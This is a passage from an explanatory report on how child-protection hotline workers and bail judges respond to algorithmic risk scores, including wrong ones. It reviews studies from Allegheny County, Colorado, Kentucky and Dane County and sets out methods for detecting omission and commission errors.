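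The gap was also nine points before the tool was introduced (68% and 59%), and workers did not follow the score more readily for one group than for the other. The gap was smaller because they used information besides the score. This is evidence that they used independent judgement, but not that they were accurate, because a narrower gap does not show which departures from the score were right.

Workers also differed. In the follow-up, three of the seven workers who had handled the most reports seemed to have used much the same information as the model even before they could see a score. Another diagnostic showed that the mandatory label most affected a worker who had rarely screened in such reports before. An average for the whole hotline can therefore hide differences in how much workers check the file or defer to the label.

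### The tool today

The county replaced the version of the tool in this study in December 2018, changing the outcome it predicts, the data it uses and what the screen shows, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The tool is still in use. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, it assists with "general protective service" reports, Pennsylvania's category for concerns that do not meet the legal definition of child abuse, and screeners use it with caution. Later evaluations, such as Rittenhouse (2026), examine the tool's effect on racial disparities rather than how workers respond to faulty scores.

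The county's own description has changed too. The older page said that when a score reached the mandatory level, the allegations "must be investigated", although workers and supervisors were closing about a third of such reports. The current page says staff weigh the score alongside their experience and clinical expertise, and can open an investigation, provide services or referrals, or offer less intrusive support. It also describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", although the model predicts removal from home.

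A fault like the one in 2016 could now do more damage. In the version that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, a wrongly low score could remove a label, but the tool never recommended closing a report. The low-risk default was added later. If queries again returned zeros, the default would apply to some high-risk families with older children, and a worker who wanted to investigate would have to override it. The workers' good record on omission errors dates from before investigating a family could require an override.

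## Decisions with and without a score in child protection and the courts

Allegheny's software fault showed how hotline workers treated wrong scores, but not how they would have decided without a score. A tool can cause new errors and still reduce the total. An agency deciding whether to adopt a tool therefore needs to compare its staff's decisions with and without scores. Studies that make this comparison rarely identify which scores were wrong. They count all needless investigations and missed dangers, whatever the cause.

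If the number of investigations stays the same, the number of missed children and the number of needless investigations rise or fall by the same amount. Suppose a team investigates 300 of 1,000 reports, and 100 of the 1,000 involve a child in danger. If the team finds 50 of those children, it misses the other 50 and carries out 250 needless investigations. If a score helps it find 60 with the same 300 investigations, it misses 40 and carries out 240 needless investigations. Both counts fall by ten, which is 20% of the missed children but only 4% of the needless investigations. If the number of investigations changes, one count can fall while the other rises.

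### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran the most rigorous of these comparisons, from November 2020 to March 2022. The county's screening teams could see the score only for a random selection of households, and each household kept its status in any later report. The analysis covers 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five workers heard the full allegation before they looked up the score. They did not have to use it, but they wrote it in their notes for at least 73% of the children with an available score.

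Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each report. Children whose teams had no access to the score averaged 0.166 admissions with an injury. Access reduced this by 0.034, or 21% (p = 0.068). The standard error implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit into a harm index, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They had registered the six measures in advance, but not this way of combining them. All six measures fell, but no single fall was significant at the 5% level.

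Teams investigated about 30% of children in the trial, and access to the score did not detectably change that rate. If teams missed fewer dangers with the score, they should therefore also have made fewer needless investigations, and the trial provides some direct evidence of both. Among children whose cases the teams closed, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the teams had the score, though this difference was significant only at the 10% level. Among children the county investigated, investigators found injuries on about 11% when the team had the score and 6% when it did not. Investigators did not normally see the score, so it is unlikely to have prompted them to search harder.

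The estimated 21% reduction in injury admissions is large relative to the number of decisions the score could have changed. About half of the 4,681 children were in the group with access to the score, so the estimate implies roughly 80 fewer admissions. Teams investigated about 700 of these children after their first report. If the score changed a quarter of those decisions, each change would have had to prevent almost half an admission, yet children in the group without access averaged only 0.17 admissions each. Children averaged 2.2 reports during the trial, so teams had further chances to prevent admissions. Even so, an effect this large is plausible only if a few very badly harmed children accounted for much of it.

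The share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index also fits that explanation. It was 1.5% without the score and 0.6% with it (p = 0.004), a difference of about 20 children. Grimon and Mills had not planned this test in advance. The true effect on injuries may well be smaller than 21%, but the evidence favours a reduction in missed dangers.

The teams did not achieve this by following the score, since they investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones, with or without access to it. One reason is that the law and the new allegation, which the score did not use, often determine whether a team investigates. Another is that, within the previous year, the county had already investigated 30% of the children who scored 20, so investigating them again might have added little.

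The teams' notes suggest the score changed what they discussed. Teams with access to the score were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The reduction in harm came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could consider what had changed. Skitka's students, by contrast, performed no better on their other task when an aid monitored the gauges for them.

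Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that seeing any score helped teams only by reminding them to think about the family's history. If so, a wrong score might have helped almost as much as a correct one. The trial cannot test this because it did not record which scores were wrong. Teams may also have made errors by following some wrong scores, and the trial's averages would not show those errors.

### What following the score alone would have done

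If the score predicts harm and teams mostly did not follow it, the county might have done better by following it more closely. State law requires investigations of some low-scoring children and does not allow an investigation based on a score alone, so Grimon and Mills could not test this directly and made two estimates instead.

One estimate leaves every decision to the score. Grimon and Mills took the children whose teams had no access, ranked them by score and supposed that the county would investigate the top 30%. Where the team's decision matched the score's ranking, they used the child's actual hospital visits. The disagreements required assumptions:

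- If the team had investigated a child whom the ranking would have passed over, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation.
- If the team had closed a case that the ranking would have selected, they assumed that an investigation would have reduced the child's harm by a fixed amount, *R*.

In the second case, the child's estimated harm is max(*y* − *R*, *H*), where *y* is the harm that actually followed and *H* is the lowest possible value, meaning no relevant hospital visits. With *R* at 0.5 standard deviations, a child whose harm was 1.2 standard deviations above average would end up at 0.7, while the estimate for a child with no relevant visits would not change. Grimon and Mills used the same *R* for every child and repeated the calculation for a range of values of *R*.

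These assumptions favour the score. Under them, no child can do worse with the score than with the unaided teams, and some do better, so the score is bound to outperform those teams. Teams with access to the score still did better than the score alone when *R* was below one standard deviation, but the difference was not statistically significant. For larger values of *R*, the two performed about equally. For comparison, children who entered foster care differed from those who did not by about half a standard deviation.

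The abstract's claim that people and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation is therefore stronger than the estimates of child harm support. In practice, though, the score would probably perform worse than in this best case. Grimon and Mills argue that children benefited because investigators reached the right families, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that none of the investigations the ranking would have dropped did any good. The comparison also applies only to this tool, and a model that could use the caller's allegation might do better.

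The other estimate concerns a rule requiring teams to investigate the highest-scoring reports. Grimon and Mills examined later harm to high-scoring children whose cases the teams had closed. When teams had no access to the score, later harm among those who scored 20 was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average for the group without access, compared with about 0.1 when teams had access. Teams with access had apparently already picked out most of the endangered children who scored 20, so the rule would mainly have added investigations of children little worse off than average.

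This reasoning assumes that a child's later harm indicates how much an investigation could have prevented. Some children with many hospital visits might not have benefited from an investigation, and others might have benefited in ways that hospital records don't capture. The reasoning also assumes that teams would judge the remaining cases just as well with a rule in force. The fall from 0.6 to 0.1 is uncertain too (p = 0.07), so the estimate is a reason to doubt that this county needs a mandatory rule, but it doesn't prove that one would be useless.

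### A score that teams could see only in the morning

Haim and Vaithianathan studied another large county in the western United States, which introduced a similar score in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. The data contain about 130,000 records, each linking one child to one report, but the main analyses of screening decisions use only 6,845 or 22,792 of them.

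The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed when the score was introduced. In discussing the paper's limitations, Haim and Vaithianathan explain that they couldn't do this because unreliable timestamps kept them from separating mornings from afternoons in the period before the score. After the score was introduced, teams screened in 48% of morning reports and 37% of afternoon reports, although the average score was the same. But the sessions differed in other ways. Medical staff made a larger share of the afternoon reports, and relatives a larger share of the morning ones. The analysis adjusts for many such differences, but it can't show whether the gap existed before the score.

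Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that access to the score led teams to screen in fewer low-risk reports and to handle more of the rest through an informal assessment. When a commission error does occur, a needless informal visit burdens a family less than a formal investigation that can end in a listing on a state register. They found no matching increase in screen-ins among higher-risk reports.

The size of the effect depends on the comparison. After all adjustments, the share of low-risk reports that were screened in was about nine percentage points lower when teams used the score, but the share for very low-risk reports was hardly lower. Use was voluntary, so teams may have consulted the score on different kinds of cases. Comparing decisions by whether the score was available avoids that problem and shows a drop of about four percentage points for the lowest category, but this was not statistically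 significant after all adjustments.

Haim and Vaithianathan report that the effect was concentrated in the early months and then faded, even though teams consulted the score more often over time. They do not estimate how quickly it faded. Workers may have started to ignore the score, the score may have become less accurate, or workers may have learned from it. The county drew its morning and afternoon teams from the same staff, so a worker who learned in the morning to close a certain kind of report could do the same in the afternoon. The gap between the sessions would then shrink even if the score had permanently changed how people decided. Haim and Vaithianathan think such learning is unlikely over a short period, because each worker screened reports only a few times a month.

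### Fewer needless investigations or more missed dangers?

Haim and Vaithianathan interpret the drop in low-risk screen-ins as mainly a reduction in needless investigations. This interpretation is natural if the low scores were right, but omission errors caused by wrongly low scores would also reduce low-risk screen-ins.

Suppose a county receives 1,000 low-scoring reports, and access to the score reduces investigations from 500 to 410. The effect on children depends on how many of the 90 families that no longer get a visit have a child in danger. If 2% do, the county has avoided 88 needless investigations and missed two more children. But the score does not use the new allegation, and teams may previously have investigated these 90 because callers described something alarming. If 20% have a child in danger, the county has avoided 72 needless investigations and missed 18 more children. The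 screening rates would be the same in both cases, and the average risk of all 1,000 reports would be too if the other 910 differed enough to offset the 90.

To tell these cases apart, researchers could compare later injuries among all low-scoring children, investigated or not, when teams had the score and when they did not. More injuries when teams had the score would point to missed dangers. If injuries did not rise and the remaining investigations found problems more often, the county had probably dropped needless investigations. The injury data should come from outside the agency, as the hospital records in the Colorado trial did. Removal from home is a poor substitute because the county seldom removes a child without investigating first, so closing a dangerous case can make the removal figures look better.

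The outcomes in the morning-session study are inconclusive. In one comparison, repeat reports within about two years were less common when teams had used the score (45% against 49%), but in another they were more common (56% against 51%). Removals within 75 days were also more common when teams had used the score (0.36% against 0.13%), but these are only about 16 and 10 children. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that the increase may reflect better targeting of serious cases. It may equally reflect which cases led teams to consult the score.

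In the Colorado trial, when teams could not see the score, they were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-median score than another child with a similar score. When they could see it, the two rates were about equal. Grimon and Mills detected no rise in harm among these Black children, which suggests that many of the investigations teams no longer opened had been needless. But the trial included only 170 Black children, too few to rule out that teams missed some additional dangers when they had the score.

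### Allegheny before and after the tool

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, count needless investigations and missed dangers separately. They compare Allegheny's decisions before and after the tool's introduction in August 2016, using 79,725 reports that the law did not require the county to investigate. The later period runs to September 2019, so it includes the 17 months of the software fault.

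They counted a false negative when staff closed a report and the county removed one of the children within six months. They used two definitions of a false positive: an investigated report after which no child was removed within six months, and an investigated report in which no allegation was substantiated. Each rate is a share of all reports in the group.

| Per 1,000 reports | Before | After | Change |
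|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives, White children | 15.0 | 11.7 | −22% |
| False negatives, Black children | 30.2 | 27.0 | −11% |
| False positives by removal, White children | 370 | 356 | −4% |
| False positives by removal, Black children | 428 | 412 | −4% |
| False positives by substantiation, White children | 217 | 178 | −18% |
| False positives by substantiation, Black children | 248 | 202 | −18% |

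All the changes were statistically significant. False negatives fell mainly among high-scoring reports, and false positives fell mainly among low- and medium-scoring ones.

The two definitions of a false positive produce quite different results because neither directly measures whether an investigation was needless. A family may benefit from an investigation that does not lead to removal, for example by getting help early enough to prevent removal. Substantiation depends on what the investigator could establish and on the agency's standards at the time.

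Rittenhouse and colleagues checked their evidence on false positives against reports that the county had to investigate by law, which the tool could not affect. Among those reports, both kinds of false positive became more common over the same period, so a general change in reporting or removals is unlikely to explain the improvement elsewhere. The same check is not possible for false negatives, because the county never closes these reports without an investigation.

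Another reason for caution is that false negatives for Black children may have fallen partly because the county was removing fewer Black children. After the tool arrived, staff investigated about 40 fewer of every 1,000 reports involving Black children. False positives by removal (investigations that did not end in removal) account for only 16 of those 40. If both figures cover the same reports, the other 24 or so were investigations that would have ended in removal, so removals fell after investigations as well as after closures. For White children, the same arithmetic gives about eight more removals after investigations and three fewer after closures, which is what better detection of danger would produce.

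Rittenhouse and colleagues give much of the credit to the high-risk protocol, under which staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a high-scoring report. The Colorado estimate that a mandatory rule would add little need not contradict this, because it compares such a rule with teams that already had the score, while the Allegheny figures compare having both the score and the protocol with having neither. Allegheny also relied on individual screeners and their supervisors, who may have benefited more from a default than a team of five would. The data cannot separate the effect of the protocol from that of the score.

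The people who developed these tools also helped to produce the evidence. Vaithianathan led development of the tools used in Allegheny and in the Colorado trial, and she co-wrote both the morning-session study and the Allegheny evaluation. Putnam-Hornstein also worked on the Allegheny tool and co-wrote that evaluation. Grimon and Mills did not develop the Colorado tool, but their trial is part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead. Vaithianathan's centre supplied the scores and ran the random assignment. A coding error at the centre overwrote the status of some children, and Grimon and Mills excluded 238 of them.

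This makes safeguards more important, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong. The trial has the best safeguards: random assignment, outcomes registered in advance, and hospital records that the developers did not have. In the other two studies, the researchers had more choice about which groups and outcomes to compare.

### Judges and recommendations

A judge often sees a recommendation and can depart from it in either direction. Randomised evidence is scarce, and Grimon and Mills note that one trial of a bail score involved a single judge. Most of what researchers know about judges comes from mistakes and changes in the rules.

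In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (2012), Bushway, Owens and Piehl used mistakes much like Allegheny's. About one in ten of the worksheets they examined, which Maryland court staff and lawyers had used to calculate recommended sentences, contained an error. They redid the calculations to see how sentences responded to the mistaken part of a recommendation.

In violent cases, mistakenly high recommendations affected sentences only about half as much as recommendations usually do. Judges followed mistakenly low recommendations more closely, whereas Allegheny's hotline workers coped better with scores that were too low than with scores that were too high. In drug cases, judges discounted mistakes by about half. In property cases, mistakes had no detectable effect on sentences, possibly because judges see so many of these cases that they need the guidelines less.

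In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined whether bail judges improve on an algorithm when they override it. This is difficult to measure because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have committed misconduct if released, a problem known as selective labels. The researchers used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges would detain, and the behavior of those defendants helps to estimate what detained defendants would have done.

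They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. When that share is fixed, as when the number of investigations is fixed, the two kinds of mistake rise and fall together. A judge who does worse than the algorithm releases more people who later commit misconduct and detains more who would not have.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10%, who did better than the algorithm, seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked and to react less strongly to striking events.

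This record is much worse than that of the Colorado teams, whose departures from the score seem to have helped children. The Colorado workers had an advantage because they knew the allegation, which was not among the tool's inputs. They also had to explain their reasoning to colleagues before the team decided. The Colorado trial measured the average result of whole teams using a score, while Angelova, Dobbie and Yang looked at individual judges. Some workers in Colorado may have had poor judgement that their colleagues corrected.

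Recommendations can also change decisions without changing anyone's view of the risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024), Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. For defendants near the cut-off, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 40%. Albright's explanation is that judges can expect less blame for a released defendant's violent crime if they followed a recommendation than if they acted alone.

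A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose detaining a defendant causes the judge 2 units of trouble, and the blame for releasing someone who commits a serious crime causes her 10. She will release anyone whose risk is below 2/10, or 20%. If a lenient recommendation halves the blame to 5 units, the limit rises to 2/5, or 40%. She will now release a defendant with a 30% risk, even though her estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

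Haim and Vaithianathan looked for a similar effect in child protection, where the screen showed a colour and a risk category but no explicit recommendation. They compared reports just above and below each boundary between categories. Crossing from orange to red, or from "high" to "very high", increased screen-ins and formal investigations, although the underlying risk was almost the same. Crossing most other boundaries made no detectable difference. Workers may have treated red as an instruction, or worried about having to defend closing a red case.

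A lenient recommendation makes judges more willing to release people because it gives them cover from blame. This reduces needless detention, but it adds omission errors when the recommendation rests on a wrongly low score. A harsh recommendation could do the reverse, because a judge who releases someone against advice is open to more blame if things go wrong. Reading the file more carefully would not prevent such errors if the judge already knows the risk and is trying to avoid blame.

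## How to detect each error

An agency's own decisions largely determine which of its errors it can detect. If a child welfare hotline sends an investigator to a family whose child is safe, the investigator finds no danger, and the records then contain evidence of the commission error. If a worker closes a report about a child in danger, nobody visits the family, and the omission error stays hidden unless somebody calls again or the child ends up in hospital.

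*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its name. A label is the true outcome of a case, and the decision determines which outcomes are observed. In the paper's example, bail, a released defendant who commits a crime reveals an omission error. A commission error stays hidden because a detained defendant has no opportunity to miss a court date, so nobody can find out whether he would have turned up.

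| | Acting against the person | Leaving the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Investigation: a needless visit comes to light | Closed report: a missed danger stays hidden |
| Bail court | Detention: a needless detention stays hidden | Release: a missed danger comes to light |

Investigating a family produces information about it, but detaining a defendant prevents anyone from seeing how they would have behaved if released, and so whether the judge was right. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) draws a related distinction between "selective intervention", in which an organisation gives resources to people at high risk, and "selective opportunity", in which it grants something such as a loan or release and tries to avoid a bad outcome. Medical tests resemble investigations. A doctor who orders a needless test gets a negative result, but one who sends a heart patient home untested may never learn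 of the mistake.

### What staff and managers can learn

A hotline worker who hears anything about her past cases mostly hears about investigations, including those that found nothing. These can teach her to distrust high scores but give her little reason to distrust low ones. A bail judge hears about released defendants who committed new crimes, and can learn to distrust low scores but not high ones. If both adjust to what they hear, the worker will drift towards omission errors and the judge towards commission errors. Other pressures, such as fear of blame for a child's death, could outweigh this drift.

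Agency statistics have the same gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that before the county began using the Allegheny tool, it accepted 18% of investigated reports for services and connected another 19% to an already open case. Afterwards, the shares were 21% and 23%. Both increases suggest that fewer investigations were needless, but these figures leave out every report that staff closed.

An agency can raise the success rate of its investigations by missing more children in danger. Suppose it finds 90 children in danger through 450 investigations, a success rate of 20%. If it drops the 150 least promising investigations, ten of which would have found a child in danger, it finds 80 children through 300 investigations, and the success rate rises to 27%. Similarly, a court can reduce crime among released defendants by detaining more people.

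If developers train a model on these records, the gap can also distort its scores. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes this problem in electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors may test a patient with a normal recording because something else worries them, such as severe chest pain. A normal recording can then look like a sign of danger among tested patients, although it isn't one among untested patients.

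Statisticians often handle missing outcomes by giving extra weight to observed cases that resemble the missing ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections of this kind often fail. If every worker closes a certain type of report, there are no investigated reports of that type to weight more heavily. The paper proposes using experts' consistent decisions to fill in some of the missing outcomes. This should help where the experts are right, but if they all overlook the same danger, the model will learn the same error. More generally, *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) argues that every method of filling in detained defendants' missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

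### Recalculating the scores

Recalculation needs no outcomes, so it can find wrong scores in both directions, including those of closed reports and detained defendants. An agency can do it in four steps:

1. When a score appears on the screen, save it with the time, the model version and the value of every input.
2. Recompute each input from the source databases as they stood at that time, and run the model again.
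3. Compare the inputs one by one, as well as the final scores.
4. List the cases whose corrected score falls on the other side of a threshold, and have someone read those files.

Comparing inputs helps to locate a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated how often each of the Allegheny tool's inputs differed from its recalculated value. For the six yes-or-no inputs that differed most often, they then compared how often the original and recalculated values were zero. The extra zeros suggested a fault in the database queries. Comparing only the final scores would have revealed a fault without locating it. The saved copy is also important because a family's records can change after the call.

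Running the same software twice will reproduce any mistake in its formula, so the inspectorate needed a separate, corrected calculation to measure the effect of the swapped formulas in the Dutch probation tool. Recalculation also can't find a wrong entry in the database, such as the miscounted jail days in San Francisco. Someone has to compare a sample of entries with the original court, jail or hospital records, though this won't reveal facts that nobody recorded.

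A worker who closed a report whose score was too low may have made an omission error, and one who investigated a report whose score was too high may have made a commission error. Whether they did depends on what else they knew.

### Override logs and agreement rates

An override log records each displayed score, any recommendation, the worker's decision and the reason for it. Managers should use it to calculate the override rate separately for each score band, because an overall rate can hide large differences in how workers treat high and low scores. If workers closed a third of high-scoring reports but never investigated a low-scoring one, the overall rate would not show that they had never overridden a low score.

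At a hotline, the log is most informative about commission errors. When workers follow a high score, investigators visit the family, so the agency can compare their findings with the model's prediction. Among low scores, the agency learns only about the reports that workers investigated despite the score. If many of those families are in trouble, some low scores are wrong, but the agency cannot tell from the log how many wrong ones workers accepted. In a bail court, the evidence comes from defendants whom judges released despite high scores. If most of them stay out of trouble, either the judge chose them well or their scores were too high.

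*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that the agreement rate, the share of decisions that match a tool's recommendation, does not distinguish people who follow the advice from people who would have reached the same answer alone. Managers often use this rate to judge whether staff rely on a tool too much.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows how much difference this can make. At a first hearing there, the judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without any payment. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the same points score as in San Francisco, together with a formula that turns it into a recommendation. A computer can work out the recommendation for every case, so researchers know how often the judge agreed with recommendations that never appeared. The counts below come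 from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| PSA recommendation | Judge agreed without seeing it | Judge agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Both | 659 of 943 (70%) | 716 of 948 (76%) |

The judge agreed with 89% of lenient recommendations when shown them and 85% when not, so the 89% alone doesn't show that the judge was accepting them uncritically. Access to the recommendations raised agreement by about 3 percentage points for signature bonds, 8 for cash bail and 5.6 overall. The overall increase is statistically clear, but the difference between the increases for signature bonds and cash bail could be due to chance.

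Following good advice is sensible, so proving that advice influenced a decision does not establish over-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance as the share of cases with wrong advice in which a person switches from a different initial answer to the advised one. To calculate that share, a researcher must know which advice was wrong and what the person's initial answer was, but an ordinary log contains neither.

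*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that more agreement with AI advice can look like better judgement. In an experiment with four ways of presenting the advice, people rightly followed or rightly rejected it in 61.8% of decisions with the simplest display and 66.9% with the richest. The share rose because people agreed more often with a system that was right in 75% of trials, not because they had become better at telling good advice from bad. If the system had usually been wrong, the same change in behaviour would have lowered the share.

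### Planted cases

A planted case is a test report to which the agency has deliberately attached a wrong score. The agency therefore knows which scores are wrong, which it can't tell from the log alone. Planted cases can reveal both errors, and the agency can test for each equally often, even where one is rare in ordinary work.

A supervisor might take old reports whose outcomes are well established, disguise the families and prepare three versions of each report, one with a wrong score, one with the correct score and one with no score. Each worker sees only one version of a report. Suppose workers close a dangerous report 50% of the time when the score is wrongly low, 20% when there is no score and 10% when the score is correct. The wrong score then raises the rate of omission errors by a net 30 percentage points compared with no score. The increase is 40 points compared with the correct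 score, because workers also lose a useful warning. The supervisor can measure commission errors the same way, using harmless reports with wrongly high scores.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) used a simpler version of this design with clinicians. The clinicians first diagnosed three patients unaided. Some then saw an AI system's predictions, including inaccurate ones, and the researchers compared diagnoses made with and without the predictions. Since the unaided cases always came first, practice or tiredness could explain part of any difference. Presenting cases with and without predictions in random order avoids this problem.

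To test workers without putting real families at risk, an agency can add invented reports with wrong scores to the real queue and withdraw them before an investigator leaves the office. This still takes workers' time away from real callers. The agency could instead run the test in a separate training session, but De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that workers may treat a hypothetical call differently from a real allegation. Test reports also have to be rare, because workers who see a wrong score every hour will become more watchful than usual, and the test will overstate how many errors they catch.

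These tests measure how often people follow wrong scores, and recalculation shows how often wrong scores occur. Suppose a hotline has 5,000 low-scored reports a year, and recalculation shows that 150 of them should have had high scores. A 50% closure rate then implies about 75 omission errors. Without a score, workers would have closed about 30 of the 150, so the wrong scores cause a net increase of about 45 errors. This estimate assumes that the planted reports are about as hard to judge as the real ones.

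### A second look at closed reports

To find omission errors that recalculation cannot reveal, such as those due to missing records, an agency can have experienced staff review a random sample of closed, low-scored reports. A computer should draw the sample, because supervisors would tend to choose reports that already look doubtful, and the result would not apply to the rest. The reviewers should not see the score or the original decision, because either could lead them to repeat the first worker's error.

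When missed cases are rare, reviewers can easily find none in a random sample of 300 reports. If a fraction *p* of all such reports are missed cases, the probability that the sample contains none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This probability equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%, which is the 95% upper bound on the fraction of missed cases if reviewers find none. If the hotline closed 5,000 such reports, there could therefore still be about 50 missed cases.

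Dividing 3 by the number of reports gives almost the same bound, which makes it easy to plan a review. To lower the bound to 0.1%, or five cases in 5,000, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 reports without finding anything. One finding among 300 reports raises the bound to about 1.6%, or nearly 80 cases.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise a missed case when they read one. If they recognise only half, the upper bound doubles to 2%, or about 100 cases. This is a serious problem for omission errors, because a file that produced a low score and misled the worker may mislead the reviewer too. An agency can measure how often reviewers recognise missed cases by adding to their sample reports on children who later proved to be in danger, with all later information removed. If reviewers pick out 30 of 40 such reports, they recognise about 75%, and the bound becomes 0.99%/0.75,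 or 1.3%. That is about 66 cases, and somewhat more after allowing for the small number of test reports. Children whose danger later came to light may also have been easier to recognise than the rest, in which case 75% is too high.

Reviewers can recognise more errors if they have information that the worker lacked, such as records from another state or a call to the child's school. They then need to judge separately whether the child was in danger and whether the worker could have known.

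Reviewing more reports from groups where errors are likely makes the review more efficient. Families without recorded history are an obvious group, since the model has the least data on them. The agency can still estimate the total number of errors as long as it draws reports at random within each group and weights the groups by their true size.

The same method works less well for needless detention. A second judge can read a detained defendant's file and say that she would have released him, but this only compares one opinion with another. A hotline agency could in principle visit a random sample of the families whose reports it closed and see what it had missed. To run a similar check, a court would have to release a random sample of the people it meant to detain, which few would accept.

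### Hospital records and later reports

Records from outside the agency can reveal harm to children whom nobody investigated. The agency links its reports to hospital records by name and date of birth, counts visits after the date of each report, and compares the rates between groups. This method mainly detects omission errors, because a hospital visit can't show that an investigation was unnecessary.

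*Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, by Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, linked 47,305 children reported in Allegheny County to records at a Pittsburgh children's hospital. It compared the 5% of children with the highest risk scores to the 50% with the lowest.

| Reason for hospital visit | Highest-scoring 5%, per 1,000 | Lowest-scoring 50%, per 1,000 |
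|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Cancer visits were not associated with the scores. The researchers included them as a check because abuse does not cause cancer, so a link would have suggested that high-scoring children simply used this hospital more.

The score clearly identified children at greater risk of injury. But the low-scoring group was about ten times as large as the high-scoring group, so it would have had roughly as many visits for abuse injuries and more than three times as many for injuries of any kind. An agency that looks for harm only among high-scoring children will overlook much of it. All the reports dated from before the county introduced the tool, so the tool could not have caused omission errors in these cases.

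Researchers can also use linked records to test whether a score leads staff to miss more children, as in the Colorado trial, but severe outcomes are often too rare to detect a difference. A study would need about 235,000 children in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant fall from 0.2 to 0.1 abuse injuries per 1,000 children. Broader measures need fewer children but include many ordinary accidents. Linked records can show whether harm is more common in one group than another, but they seldom show whether a particular closure was a mistake.

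An agency can also start from confirmed cases in its files and check how it handled earlier reports about the same children. Grimon and Mills calculated from California investigations between 2014 and 2019 that most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that staff closed without investigating. This suggests that omission errors are common, but those closures were not necessarily all wrong, because some of the danger may have begun later. The calculation also leaves out children who came to no harm after staff closed their reports. Retrieving the old risk scores would at least show which closures followed a low score.

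### Deaths and serious incidents

When a child dies or a released defendant kills someone, a review can reconstruct a single decision in far more detail than any statistical method can. Reviewers should retrieve the score that was displayed, recalculate it, and find out who saw it and what else the decision-maker knew. If the score was wrong, as in the San Francisco case, they should check whether the same fault affected other cases, including those in which no one was harmed.

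Incident reviews can't measure how often omission errors occur because they start from the worst outcomes. A decision that led to a death also tends to look careless in hindsight, even if it was reasonable. One way to reduce this hindsight bias is to give reviewers several closed reports with similar scores and allegations, without telling them which one preceded a death. If they can't pick it out, the original worker probably couldn't have either.

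Commission errors get no comparable review. A needless investigation or a needless week in jail rarely prompts an inquiry, although complaints and appeals reveal some cases. At a hotline, incident reviews provide some of the missing feedback about closed reports. In bail, they add to what judges already hear about releases that went wrong, but they don't reveal needless detention.

### Providing the score at random

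The methods above identify wrong scores or missed cases, but a randomised trial can show whether access to a score changes the total number of errors of each type, even though some outcomes remain unseen. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) set out the method in the published version of their Dane County analysis.

Researchers could randomly assign defendants to two groups of 1,000 and show the judge a recommendation for only one group. After the hearings, they could count new crimes among the released defendants, but they wouldn't know how the detained defendants would have behaved if released.

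| | Without the recommendation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Released, new crime (omission error) | 180 | 165 |
| Released, no new crime | 570 | 575 |
| Cash bail, outcome if released unknown | 250 | 260 |

The researchers can count omission errors directly, and these fell by 15. Commission errors occur among the people given cash bail, so nobody can count them directly. But because of random assignment, both groups should contain the same number of people who would commit no crime if released, apart from chance differences. If the judge released five more of these people in the second group, five fewer of them must have received cash bail, so commission errors fell by five.

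The trial identifies the difference in error rates between the two ways of deciding, but not the error rate of either. The total number of commission errors could have fallen from 200 to 195 or from 50 to 45. The difference is enough to decide whether to provide the recommendation.

To weigh the two errors against each other, Ben-Michael and colleagues count each omission error as 1 and each commission error as a number *ℓ*. The change in total loss is then

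Δ*L* = Δ(omission errors) + *ℓ* × Δ(commission errors).

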